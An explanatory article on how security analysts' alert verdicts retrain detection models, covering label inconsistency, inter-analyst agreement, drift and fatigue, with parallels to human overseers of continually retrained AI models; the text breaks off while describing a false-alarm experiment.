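# What security alert triage teaches about inconsistent overseers of continually retrained models

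## How does an analyst's verdict on an alert change the detector?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems and investigates signs of attack. Some organisations staff their own, while others hire a company that watches many customers at once. Much of the daily work starts with alerts, which are notices from a detector that some activity may be an attack. The detector can be anything from a hand-written rule about failed logins to a machine-learning model.

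*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts usually divide the work of deciding what an alert means. Tier 1 analysts triage each alert, making the first decision on whether to dismiss it or pass it on. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that are passed on. Tier 3 analysts reconstruct past attacks and look for ones nobody has noticed.

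The analyst records the decision as a verdict, normally one of three. "True positive" means a real attack, and "false positive" means the detector was wrong. "Benign positive" means the alert correctly matched what its rule describes, but the activity was legitimate. For example, a company's own security staff may scan its network for weak points and set off the rule against scanning.

Many organisations then feed the verdict back into the system that raises, ranks or closes later alerts. The system's owner often keeps updating it with the newest verdicts, which is continual retraining. This makes the analysts overseers, meaning people or AI systems whose judgements train or correct a model. Developers of AI models such as chatbots do much the same. They collect judgements of a model's answers, train on them, release the updated model and collect judgements of its answers. In both cases,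 overseers disagree, tire and change their standards, and the model learns from whatever judgements they record.

No known field study follows the same analysts' verdicts through successive versions of a detector and measures the result. The evidence comes from separate sources: studies of analysts, reports on deployed systems (often by the companies that sell them) and simulations.

### How rare real attacks are

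In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts produced between 2018 and 2022 by the SOC's network monitor at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The SOC had a team of nine guarding a network with more than 17,000 active users. The monitor produced about 134,000 alerts a day in the first part of that period and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. An automatic blocking system dealt with 45% of the alerts in the second part, which left nearly 14,000 a day for people to handle.

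For the second period the researchers worked out, as far as they could, why each alert had fired.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign positive | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Over twenty months, about one in 13,000 alerts came from a real attack, a share called the prevalence. Even that figure overstates how much a model could learn, because the 1,114 alerts from real attacks trace back to only three successful attacks. A single break-in at a database server set off 1,101 of them in under four hours one morning.

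Some attacks raise no alert, so analysts' verdicts cannot train the detector to catch them. Of the eleven successful attacks that the SOC documented between 2018 and 2022, four were discovered through users or other outside parties, not the network monitor.

The numbers come from one SOC on an unusually open research network and exclude alerts from software on individual machines. Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts afterwards with the help of two analysts, so the numbers don't show what verdicts analysts gave at the time. The sorting rules were deliberately cautious, and the cause of nearly a quarter of the alerts still remained unclear.

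### Four routes from the verdict to the detector

The most familiar way a verdict changes the detector is as a training label. A learning algorithm uses past alerts and their verdicts to fit a model that predicts the verdict from an alert's features. Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response works this way, as does AACT, a system from the security company Sophos that closes some alerts automatically. One label among thousands usually changes such a model very little, and only at the next training run.

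A verdict can also take effect immediately, as an input the system uses on later alerts. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, an AI system that gives its own verdicts, has a memory for this. When analysts overrule the agent on a reported email, they can write down why and choose to use that reason to teach it. The agent rewrites the reason as a "lesson", which the analyst checks and saves. The agent then uses the lesson as evidence on similar emails. As of May 2026, this worked only for email alerts.

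One person's opinion can influence many later verdicts this way, so Microsoft has added a consistency check. If new feedback conflicts with an earlier lesson, the agent flags the conflict, and someone has to reword the new feedback or reject the old, which only an administrator can do. Because the check only compares pieces of feedback with each other, it cannot establish which analyst is right, and whoever wrote first has the advantage until an administrator steps in.

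A model can also send the alerts it is uncertain about to an analyst, whose answer settles the alert and can serve as training data. This is called active learning when the aim is better training data, and learning to defer when the aim is to hand over cases the model would probably get wrong. Ndichu and colleagues list learning to defer among the methods for triage. Their example is a 2025 preprint that entered their core set of studies only under an exception for recent work, so this approach looks more like a research idea than established practice. An answer given this way probably affects the detector more than a routine verdict does, because it covers a case the model is uncertain about, though analysts may well be uncertain about the same cases.

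The oldest way to turn a verdict into a change in the detector is to add an exclusion, a condition that stops a detection rule from firing in a given circumstance. This needs no learning algorithm. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives* and found that analysts regularly review past alerts and tune the rules themselves. One interviewee had a customer who sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. Every sale set off an alert, because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to insert it into web forms. The team could not switch the rule off, since real attacks use the same words. A narrow exclusion for that shop's orders would be the obvious fix. Public rules in Sigma, a shared format for detection rules, also contain exclusions, and researchers have studied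 how these change over time.

Judgements about past cases can also lead to new rules. At the supercomputing centre, intruders used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency, and the network monitor raised no alert. The SOC then wrote a rule for mining, which later detected an insider mining cryptocurrency.

An exclusion is much blunter than a label because it silences everything that matches it as soon as someone saves it. After that, no matching alerts arrive that might show it was wrong. An exclusion can also block the other routes. Microsoft tells customers to disable any tuning rule that automatically closes alerts they want the triage agent to classify, because the agent skips closed alerts.

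### One loop in detail: Copilot Guided Response

In *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Freitas and Gharib (2024) describe a complete feedback loop in Copilot Guided Response, which Microsoft launched in April 2024. The product recommends a verdict on each incident, a group of alerts that share evidence such as a file or an address, and suggests similar past incidents and actions to take. The account is Microsoft's own, but it is detailed enough to trace a verdict through the whole loop.

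The loop begins when an analyst at a Microsoft customer grades an incident as a true positive, false positive or benign positive, which Microsoft also calls "informational". Once a week, separately for each geographic region, Microsoft collects alerts from the previous 7 to 180 days, along with any grades they have. The time span depends on how much data the region's computers can process. Each alert becomes a row of 67 numerical features plus a few categories, including the detector that fired and the organisation where it fired.

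Including the organisation lets the model learn local habits, such as one SOC grading a certain alert benign where another grades it false. But Microsoft uses a generic value for any organisation or detector with fewer than ten alerts, so the model handles the smallest customers according to what others have done.

Next the system merges alerts into incidents. If an incident has several grades, the system uses the majority grade and treats a tie as a true positive. Treating ties this way is cautious, since a needless investigation usually does less harm than a missed attack. But it also hides disagreement, because an incident with one vote for "attack" and one for "harmless" enters the training data as an attack, indistinguishable from a unanimous one. Freitas and Gharib do not specify whether the competing grades come from different people or from different alerts within the incident.

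At this point, the system drops incidents without a grade. To save memory, it then keeps at most 1,000 incidents per grade for any one combination of detectors. This cap can turn a lopsided set of verdicts into a nearly even one. If customers had dismissed 50,000 incidents from one combination as benign and graded 900 as attacks, a ratio of roughly 55 to 1, the training set would hold 1,000 benign incidents and 900 attacks.

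A random forest, a model made of several hundred decision trees that vote, then learns to predict the grade. Before release, Microsoft compares the new model's score, which measures agreement with customers' grades, with the scores of previous models. The new score has to stay within a few percentage points of the old ones but need not improve, because new detectors and products keep arriving and push it up or down. A sudden fault in the data would probably show up in the score. But if analysts everywhere slowly became more lenient, the grades used for training and testing would shift together, and the score could stay level.

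The released model processes new alerts every 15 minutes. It shows recommendations only where they are expected to be right 90% of the time, which covers 41% of incidents. Analysts see the recommendation and grade the incident, and their grades become available for the next week's training. Freitas and Gharib do not mention separating grades given with a recommendation on screen from grades given without one.

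The model averaged 0.87 on macro-F1 across twelve regions when reproducing analysts' grades. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false calls and gives the three grades equal weight. In the one region that Freitas and Gharib break down further, 81.1% of the errors were cases where either the analyst or the model chose "benign positive". They attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition of the term, which leads to inconsistent grading both between SOCs and within them.

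They call the more dangerous error, classing an attack as benign or false, rare at 2.4% of all 9,160 incidents in the test. But customers had graded 1,149 of those incidents as true positives, and the model put 220 of these, or 19%, into one of the two harmless classes.

The paper came with GUIDE, a public dataset from that same region with a million graded incidents from 6,100 organisations. Freitas and Gharib call the grades "ground truth". The dataset includes the organisation, the detector and the grade, but not which analyst gave it, and covers only two weeks, so nobody can use it to check whether two analysts agree or whether one analyst's standard changed over a year.

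The mix of grades differs greatly from that of the alerts in Illinois. Across the twelve regions, 19% of graded incidents were true positives, 35% false and 46% benign. Part of the difference comes from counting incidents rather than single alerts, and part from the cap, which reduces the number of repetitive cases. Definitions also contribute, because Yang and colleagues reserve "true attack" for successful ones, while a customer may reasonably grade a blocked attempt as a true positive. Analysts also provide only selective labels, meaning labels that exist only for the cases someone chose to examine, and Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that these bias the training.

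Microsoft's documentation from April 2026 still lists a triage recommendation with the same three grades but gives no retraining schedule, so it is unclear whether the weekly cycle continues. Organisations can now upload their own procedures, a feature Microsoft presented at its 2025 Ignite conference, so a customer's written policy can influence the recommendations alongside its analysts' past grades. Administrators also decide whether Microsoft may use their organisation's Copilot data to improve its security models.

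The larger change is the triage agent, which closes alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the rest open for people. In March 2026, *Security Copilot in Defender*, a post on Microsoft's blog by cristinadagamah (2026), announced that the agent was being extended from phishing emails to some alerts about user accounts and cloud systems. Guided response was still available alongside it. Microsoft's *defender news* lists Amir Gharib, co-author of the 2024 paper, as a speaker at Ignite in November 2026. The session, "The Alert Is Dead", is about how people and AI should split the work.

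### Why a verdict is not the truth

Microsoft's customers pick a grade from a menu, but Zhu (2022), in *Automated False Positive Filtering for esNetwork Alerts*, had no such ready-made labels and spent most of an internship at the security company eSentire trying to create them. The company's platform judged alerts in batches, so one genuine alert marked the whole batch as genuine. Repeats of an attack that had already gone to the analysts counted as false positives, because nobody needed to hear about it twice. Treating repeats this way is sensible for organising work, but it labels real attacks as "false" in the training data.

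At an analyst's suggestion, Zhu labeled alerts using the comments that analysts had left on filter rules. If a comment contained a word such as "benign" or "expected", Zhu labeled every alert that the rule filtered as a false positive. If it contained "alerted" or "sent", Zhu labeled them as true positives. Many comments were too ambiguous to use. Some reached no conclusion, and others were conditional, for example on whether the source address was trustworthy, which Zhu could not check. Without the ambiguous comments, only about 10% of alerts could be labeled. The resulting model was 97% accurate in validation, 88% on recent data and 58% on events that the SOC itself had reviewed. Zhu attributes this to a shortage of clear labels and of reviewed events to test on. This is one student project, so the exact size of the drop should not carry much weight, but it shows that a model can score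 well on labels derived from analysts' comments and still often disagree with the analysts.

A clean menu of verdicts would not have solved the problem, because people mean different things by the words on it. One lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the alarms at their SOC were false positives. When the researchers asked other interviewees what the term covered, several described alarms that had worked as designed. For example, a rule might correctly detect outdated versions of Java at a company that knows it runs them and has accepted the risk. An engineer at another SOC said that whether an alarm the customer already knew about was a false positive "depends on how you perceive a FP". Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consists mostly of benign positives and is therefore a poor measure of how well the detectors work.

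When a stranger on the internet tries to guess a server's password and fails, Yang and colleagues classify the event as an attack attempt, which is a separate category in their scheme. Microsoft's customers have no such category, and could defend either "true positive", because the attack was real, or "informational", because nothing came of it. The feedback form for the triage agent offers only "true positive" and "false positive", so analysts have to record a benign positive as a false positive. Yang and colleagues point out that forcing such cases into two classes is risky either way. Labelling failed attempts and benign positives as malicious can train a model to produce more alerts that nobody needs, while labelling them as benign puts activity that looks like an attack among the examples of normal behaviour.

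### Error and drift

Different kinds of error in analysts' verdicts call for different remedies. Random error does not depend on the kind of alert. For example, an analyst with forty open tickets may click the wrong grade. Having five colleagues grade the same alert and taking the majority verdict corrects this mistake.

Systematic error recurs on the same kind of alert, so collecting more verdicts reinforces it. Alahmadi and colleagues found a likely source in SOCs that work for outside customers, where analysts feel pressure to report anything doubtful because they fear looking incompetent or incurring a fine. Five analysts under the same contract might all escalate the same harmless alert, and a majority vote wouldn't correct the error.

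The standard an overseer applies to the same evidence can also change over time (overseer drift). Suppose an intruder gets in with a stolen password and the SOC takes the blame. For the next two months, its analysts grade odd logins as true positives, though they would have dismissed the same kind of login before the break-in.

Concept drift occurs when the world changes so that the same features mean something different. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described a sudden flood of ICMP traffic, which computers use to test whether they can reach each other. It looked suspicious and took up the team's time, but it came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC. Once the tool was installed, traffic that had been a reason to investigate was a sign of routine maintenance.

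Both kinds of drift appear in the training data as familiar alerts with new verdicts, so continual retraining will fit the model to both. The SOC wants this in the case of the new tool, but after the stolen password the model learns the analysts' nervous verdicts and may keep reproducing them after the analysts have calmed down. To tell which kind of drift has happened, someone has to show the analysts old alerts again or find out, independently of their verdicts, what the activity really was.

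## How far do analysts agree with one another about the same alerts?

A SOC normally needs only one verdict to close an alert, so its records seldom show whether a second analyst would have agreed. Measuring agreement requires an experiment in which several analysts judge the same alerts. The most useful experiments with working analysts come from just two SOCs, one in German-speaking Europe and one in Eindhoven, the Netherlands.

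### Twelve analysts, six real cases

In April 2025, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from the analysts' own SOC (*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 2026). The cases were some weeks old and covered 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts used their normal tools and had 30 minutes for all six cases. They could not talk to each other or use AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

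| Case | Listed answer | Judged true | Judged false | No verdict | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scheduled scan by an internal security scanner | False | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| 2. Developer traffic that a firewall rule allows | False | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Blocked connection to a server that controls malware | True | 9 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4. Windows connectivity checks | False | 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
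| 5. Data re-sent over unstable Wi-Fi | False | 2 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 6. Malicious script, already quarantined | True | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right, or 83%. Nine of the rest were wrong and three were blank. But Moosmann and colleagues count a correct explanation for only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts. (Their table of individual results adds up to 23.)

The gap was widest in case 2. Eleven analysts called it a false alarm, but only one gave the reason, writing "developer test". Another wrote "download Ubuntu", which was roughly what had happened, but this SOC would normally want someone to investigate a software download. The alarm was false only because a firewall rule explicitly allowed that traffic for developers. Some participants confirmed that they had judged by whether the activity felt normal.

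Marking the explanations also required judgement. The three reviewers agreed on 82% of their marks before discussing the rest, and one of them initially rejected "developer test" as too vague. Moosmann and colleagues also acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but explained it badly, since they had little practice in writing explanations.

A correct verdict reached for the wrong reason does no harm as a training label for that alert, but the same reasoning can lead to a wrong verdict on a later one. An analyst who knows about the developer rule can notice when similar traffic comes from a machine the rule does not cover, while one who judges by how the traffic looks may dismiss it. Wrong reasons also matter more when a system learns from analysts' reasons, as Microsoft's triage agent does by turning their written feedback into lessons.

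Confidence and experience did not predict who explained well. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several correct explanations. The fastest participant finished in 18 minutes and was highly confident, but had not looked at details such as addresses and domains. The strongest performers compared several log fields and checked them against the company's database of machines. The study had only 12 participants, so these are observations about individuals, and a larger study might still find a modest effect of experience. For now, a SOC has little reason to weight verdicts by seniority or stated confidence.

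Many participants complained of missing information, though nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. So some of the disagreement probably arose because participants found different information in five minutes.

### Measuring agreement

The table of votes shows how often two analysts agree, which can't be read from the share of correct verdicts. In case 3, nine analysts judged the alarm true and three judged it false. Of the 66 possible pairs among these twelve analysts, 36 agreed on "true" and three agreed on "false", so 39 pairs, or 59%, agreed. The same calculation, leaving out blank answers, gives 100% for cases 1 and 2, 59% for case 4, 67% for case 5 and 82% for case 6. The average over the six cases is 78%.

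Some of that agreement would occur even if nobody looked at the evidence. Two people who each call 90% of alerts false at random will agree on 82% of them. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa is for two judges, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. Moosmann and colleagues do not report a kappa, but their individual results are enough to calculate one. The analysts gave 69 verdicts, 24 "true" and 45 "false".

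- Observed agreement: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.59 + 0.59 + 0.67 + 0.82) / 6 = 0.78
- Expected agreement: (24/69)² + (45/69)² = 0.55
- Fleiss' kappa: (0.78 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.51

The analysts therefore achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. This estimate is rough because it comes from only six hand-picked cases, and a different six could easily have given 0.3 or 0.7.

Kappa also depends heavily on the mix of cases. If the analysts had seen only the four cases listed as false alarms and had voted the same way, average agreement would rise to 82%, but kappa would drop to 0.05. This is because 41 of the 46 verdicts would be "false", so chance alone would produce 81% agreement, almost as much as the analysts reached.

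A SOC's real queue looks much more like those four cases than like the full six. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that kappa falls when one category dominates, as is normal in security, so a low kappa alongside high raw agreement does not necessarily mean poor judgement. The usual labels for kappa values, such as "moderate" and "substantial", are unreliable for such data.

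*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) gives an extreme example. Reviewers judged warnings from tools that search software for weaknesses, and on one tool's warnings, two reviewers agreed 98.3% of the time but had a kappa of 0. This can happen when one reviewer gives every warning the same rating, because the agreement expected by chance then equals the agreement observed.

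When analysts dismiss nearly every alert, raw agreement can be very high and kappa very low, so a SOC can't judge its analysts' consistency from either number alone. It helps to look separately at the alerts that at least one analyst wanted to escalate.

### When the right answer is in doubt

Case 4 involved more than 31,000 logged events in a day. An internal load balancer, a device that spreads traffic across servers, kept contacting a Microsoft address that Windows computers use to check their internet connection. Moosmann and colleagues list the case as a "trivial" false positive and count the nine analysts who called it false as correct. But they write in a footnote that this machine should never have produced such traffic, and call the case "a true alarm".

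If the footnote is right, the three analysts who judged the alarm true were correct and the other nine were wrong. The number of correct verdicts would fall from 60 to 54, which is 75% of all verdicts. A majority vote would also have mislabeled the case, by nine votes to three. Kappa would stay at 0.51 because it is calculated without reference to the right answer.

Both descriptions may be partly true. The traffic was harmless, but its source suggested that something was wrong with the machine. Whether the alarm counts as true depends on whether the SOC wants alerts about faulty machines or only about attackers.

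Two researchers chose these six cases, and the team checked them against the SOC's incident records and its database of machines. Ordinary training labels receive far less care, yet one of the six answers was still ambiguous. A dataset that treats analysts' verdicts as ground truth is likely to contain many more ambiguous cases, and a model's measured accuracy will depend on how someone happened to settle them.

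### Junior analysts in Eindhoven

*‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment that shows more about agreement on real attacks. The researchers worked with a commercial SOC in Eindhoven that hires interns from a university security programme as tier 1 analysts. Ten of these analysts each judged 80 alerts as "interesting" (worth escalating) or "not interesting". Of the 200 different alerts, 178 came from a customer's network. The researchers produced the other 22 by replaying recorded attacks, a method that can also be used to audit a SOC.

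Five of the ten analysts followed a written procedure, and the other five worked as usual. Those following the procedure considered the alert's relevance, other alerts around it, the behaviour of the machine involved and the evidence for a successful attack. The procedure set no thresholds and left the decision to the analyst. Two analysts from each group judged each alert.

A more senior analyst supplied the reference answers for 50 alerts, including all 22 from the replayed attacks.

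| | With procedure | Without procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on attack alerts | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
| Correct on other alerts | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| Alerts escalated, out of 400 verdicts | 67 | 47 |
| Cohen's kappa between analysts | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Kersten and colleagues found that the procedure raised the odds of a correct verdict by 167%, after adjusting for the type of alert. The whole gain came from attack alerts. But the researchers did not assign analysts to the groups at random. The first five recruits got the procedure and extra training in it, and the next five got neither, so part of the gain may come from differences between the analysts or from the extra training.

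Analysts who followed the procedure also escalated 25 alerts that had no reference answer, compared with 15 in the other group. The accuracy figures don't include these alerts. All the replayed attacks were among the 50 alerts with answers, so most of the extra escalations were probably false alarms.

The procedure made analysts more accurate but did not clearly make them more consistent with one another. The two kappas had wide margins of error (0.36 to 0.68 with the procedure, 0.28 to 0.64 without it), and the difference between them was not significant.

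Two analysts gave the same verdict on roughly 87% of alerts with the procedure and 89% without, but most of this agreement was on alerts they both dismissed. When one analyst escalated an alert, another analyst in the same group also escalated it only about 60% of the time with the procedure and about half the time without. These percentages are estimates from the kappas and the numbers of escalations, because the paper does not give the pairs of verdicts. A SOC that takes one verdict per alert would escalate a different set of alerts depending on who was on shift.

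Counting escalations would not reveal the problem either, because similar totals can come from quite different judgements. Among the analysts without the procedure, the one who escalated the most alerts (12 of 80) recognised only three of the eight attack alerts that had reference answers. A colleague who escalated seven recognised five of eight. These figures are not a ranking of the analysts, since the two saw partly different alerts and Kersten and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between individuals.

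Some of the mistakes look systematic. One analyst dismissed an alert about a hijacked computer contacting its controller because the exchange contained only ten packets, and the analyst believed that anything "below 50" could be dismissed. No such limit applied to this kind of alert. The number apparently came from the handling of password-guessing attacks, and an analyst who believes in it will keep making the same mistake.

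Another alert relied on an encrypted-traffic fingerprint that often produces false alarms. Two analysts without the procedure dismissed the alert partly for that reason, though it came from a replayed attack. An analyst following the procedure shared this prejudice, commenting that such alerts are "never interesting for us", but found a related alert and escalated. When two people share a prejudice, their matching errors raise measured agreement.

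### Different ways of investigating

*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) recorded how the Eindhoven analysts reach their verdicts. Five junior analysts, each with about three months' experience, thought aloud as they investigated 200 alerts. Two analysts investigated each alert, for a total of 400 investigations. Again, 22 of the alerts came from replayed attacks.

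The analysts' routines differed widely. Two usually worked through the evidence in an orderly way, starting with the rule behind the alert. Another kept switching between logs and checks on an internet address, in one case eight times, after repeatedly opening the wrong log. A fourth began a simple scan alert by checking whether the targeted machine had replied, hoping to dismiss the alert at once. Analysts looked at the machine's activity and other context in 97% of investigations, but considered related alerts or the relevance of the rule in only about half. Attack alerts took a median of eight actions, twice as many as other alerts.

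Analysts with different routines can still reach the same verdict. If a targeted machine never replied to a scan, one analyst may see that in the first log and another only after six extra steps, but both will dismiss the alert. We can't tell from the field study how often this happens, because Kersten and colleagues do not report agreement on verdicts. The 88% agreement in their paper is between the two researchers who classified the transcripts.

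The design matches the 2023 experiment in its SOC, its numbers of alerts and how they were divided among analysts. The paper does not say whether the two shared any sessions or people, so it is safer not to count them as independent evidence.

*A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* (Kersten, Darré and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller test at the same SOC that does allow a check on verdicts. Four analysts used software that guided them through the same procedure. Each of 20 alerts went to two analysts, and 36 of the 40 verdicts were correct. In no case did both analysts get the same alert wrong, so they disagreed on four alerts and agreed on the other 80%. Because half of the alerts came from attacks, chance would produce only about 50% agreement, and kappa is roughly 0.6. That is higher than in the 2023 experiment, even though raw agreement was lower.

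### Mistakes or different standards?

In one of the four errors in that test, the analyst correctly judged a scan to be "malicious but not successful" but marked it as interesting. At this SOC an unsuccessful attempt is not worth escalating, so the verdict counted as wrong.

Blocked attacks also led to conflicting verdicts in another SOC. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafted reports for analysts there. Its verdict matched the analyst's on 72 tickets and conflicted on seven, all of which the assistant had labelled malicious and the analyst closed as benign. Some of the seven concerned traffic that the defences had already dropped. The assistant had classified the traffic itself, while the analyst considered whether anything remained to be done. One of the weakest performers in Moosmann and colleagues' study reasoned like the analyst, writing "action was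 prevented, it is OK", but the SOC in that study counted a blocked connection to a malware server as a true alarm.

Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, account for such differences in the design of their system for a large company's SOC. It learns from analysts' daily decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts, which the researchers treat as evidence of that company's priorities and tolerance for risk, not as universal truth. The system is meant to merge individual analysts' differing standards into one written standard for an AI agent to follow. They give the example of an indicator that once called for escalation but can be dismissed after the company blocks it at the edge of its network.

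This is a sensible way to read many disagreements, but not the one involving the analyst with the 50-packet limit, whose standard was also consistent but wrong for the alert. The verdicts alone don't show which kind of disagreement has occurred. To find out, someone has to ask both analysts what they saw and what they thought the verdict meant, and Moosmann and colleagues' results suggest that the answers will often be poor.

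### How far the numbers carry

Participants in both SOCs worked under conditions that differ from a normal shift, which probably raised agreement in some ways and lowered it in others. Moosmann and colleagues made their participants work alone, though 92% of them said they would normally consult a colleague when unsure. Talking to colleagues would probably bring verdicts closer together and catch some errors. Most participants also wanted more time. But people who know that researchers are studying them may take more care than they would late in a night shift.

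The mix of alerts was also unrealistic. Attacks made up a third of Moosmann and colleagues' cases and 11% of the alerts in the 2023 Eindhoven experiment, but they are far rarer among real alerts. Neither study tested the effects of that rarity or of tiredness.

The participants were mostly new to analyst work. The Eindhoven analysts were interns, and none of the 12 in the other SOC had been an analyst for more than three years, although most had long careers in IT. Senior analysts might agree more, or they might agree less because they have had longer to develop their own habits. The Eindhoven analysts also had similar backgrounds and the same basic training, so they should be more alike than analysts across the thousands of organisations whose verdicts feed a product such as Microsoft's.

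A kappa near 0.5 is therefore a rough indication of how much junior analysts agree when each judges a varied set of alerts alone. A simulation should not use it as the known error rate of analysts in general.

### Would the same analyst give the same verdict twice?

Two analysts may disagree because they have different standards, or because each would give a different answer on another day. To tell these apart, a study would have to show the same person the same alert again, after enough time to forget it. No known study has done this in a SOC. The analysts in Kersten and colleagues' field study met the same attack several times, but through different alerts. Moosmann and colleagues used cases that the SOC had already handled, but did not compare the new verdicts with any the same people had given the first time.

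The closest evidence from security concerns the severity of software weaknesses. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 59 people scored two weaknesses each with a standard rating system and scored them again nine months later. Depending on the weakness, about 35% to 55% of them chose a different severity the second time. This probably overstates how often an analyst would reverse a verdict on an alert. Severity has several levels, so there are more ways to change a rating, and the researchers deliberately included weaknesses that people had scored inconsistently the first time.

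A much stronger study covers fingerprint examiners, whose decisions are closer to triage. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had compared about seven months earlier, without saying that the prints were repeats. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90% of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", and the changes were concentrated on particular pairs of prints. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the variation to borderline cases that examiners had to force into a category.

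The examiners' errors were partly random and partly consistent. When examiners who had wrongly ruled out a match saw the same prints again seven months later, they repeated the error in 30% of cases. They had wrongly ruled out about 9% of true matches in the original test, so far fewer errors would have recurred if these errors were random. Some examiners were more error-prone than others, which explains part of the excess, but some pairs of prints were also still misleading the second time. Asking the same examiner again would have exposed most of these errors but seemed to confirm the rest.

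SOC analysts would probably be less consistent than fingerprint examiners, who compare two fixed images and can officially answer "inconclusive". An analyst has to choose what evidence to look at, often in a few minutes, and may only be able to label the alert "true" or "false".

The examiners' reasons were much less stable than their decisions. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) reports that they repeated 68% of their "inconclusive" decisions on the retest, but when they had given "insufficient" detail as the reason, they gave that reason again only 21% of the time.

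## What do fatigue and the rarity of real attacks do to verdicts?

People in security often blame missed attacks on "alert fatigue". *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to mean that analysts face so many false alerts that they tend to miss real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues define it more broadly: a SOC has alert fatigue when too many alerts get no decision, when analysts label too many harmless alerts as malicious, or when accuracy falls too far during a shift.

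These definitions cover several different problems. An analyst may lose focus after hours at the screen and miss a suspicious address in the log. Another may be attentive but dismiss an alert out of habit, because the last 200 from the same detector were false. A third may read the evidence carefully but apply a different standard than they did last month. A break might help the first analyst, but it won't restore trust in a bad detector or bring back an old standard.

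### Poorer judgement or a different standard

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people can distinguish two kinds of things and how much evidence they want before saying "yes". Suppose we place each alert on a scale of how suspicious it looks to the analyst. Harmless alerts average 0 and attacks average 2. Both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some harmless alerts look more suspicious than some attacks. The analyst escalates every alert above a point called the decision criterion. The distance between the two averages is the analyst's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime").

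In our example, three analysts, one rested, one tired and one lenient, review the same 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are attacks. The tired analyst finds it harder to tell attacks from harmless alerts, so d′ falls to 1, and we assume that the criterion stays halfway between the two averages. The lenient analyst can tell them apart as well as the rested one but requires more evidence before escalating.

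| Analyst | d′ | Criterion | Attacks escalated (of 100) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 9,900) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 2 | 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 | 84% |
| Tired | 1 | 0.5 | 69 | 3,055 | 69% |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.5 | 69 | 661 | 93% |

The tired analyst and the lenient analyst miss the same number of attacks, but the tired one escalates almost five times as many harmless alerts. A SOC that counted only missed attacks could not tell them apart.

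With real verdicts, we can work backwards from the hit rate (the share of attacks escalated) and the false escalation rate (the share of harmless alerts escalated):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false escalation rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance on the bell curve. For the lenient analyst, z(69%) is 0.5 and z(6.7%) is −1.5, which gives a d′ of 2. For the tired analyst, the two values are 0.5 and −0.5, which gives a d′ of 1.

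The lenient analyst also gets more verdicts right than the rested one, because nearly all alerts are harmless and dismissing them is usually correct. A criterion of about 3.3 would produce the most correct verdicts, 99% of them, but would catch only 10 of the 100 attacks. The rested analyst's criterion is the best choice only if missing an attack is 99 times as bad as a needless escalation. So the right criterion depends on how bad the SOC considers each kind of mistake, and a rise in the share of correct verdicts may just mean that analysts are letting more attacks through.

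In practice a tired analyst may also become more lenient, perhaps to get through the queue, and then both numbers change at once.

### Do more false alarms make people judge worse?

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested this with 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mostly recruited through computing mailing lists and security courses. They played junior analysts and judged alarms about "impossible travel", where one user logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Mobile devices and virtual private networks could cause false alarms by making users appear to be somewhere else. A playbook gave typical travel times and advice on spotting false alarms.

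The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, one in which 25 of the 50 alarms were false and one in which 43 were (86%). They did not tell participants how reliable the alarms were, and they gave no feedback during the main task. They dropped one participant who failed an attention check.

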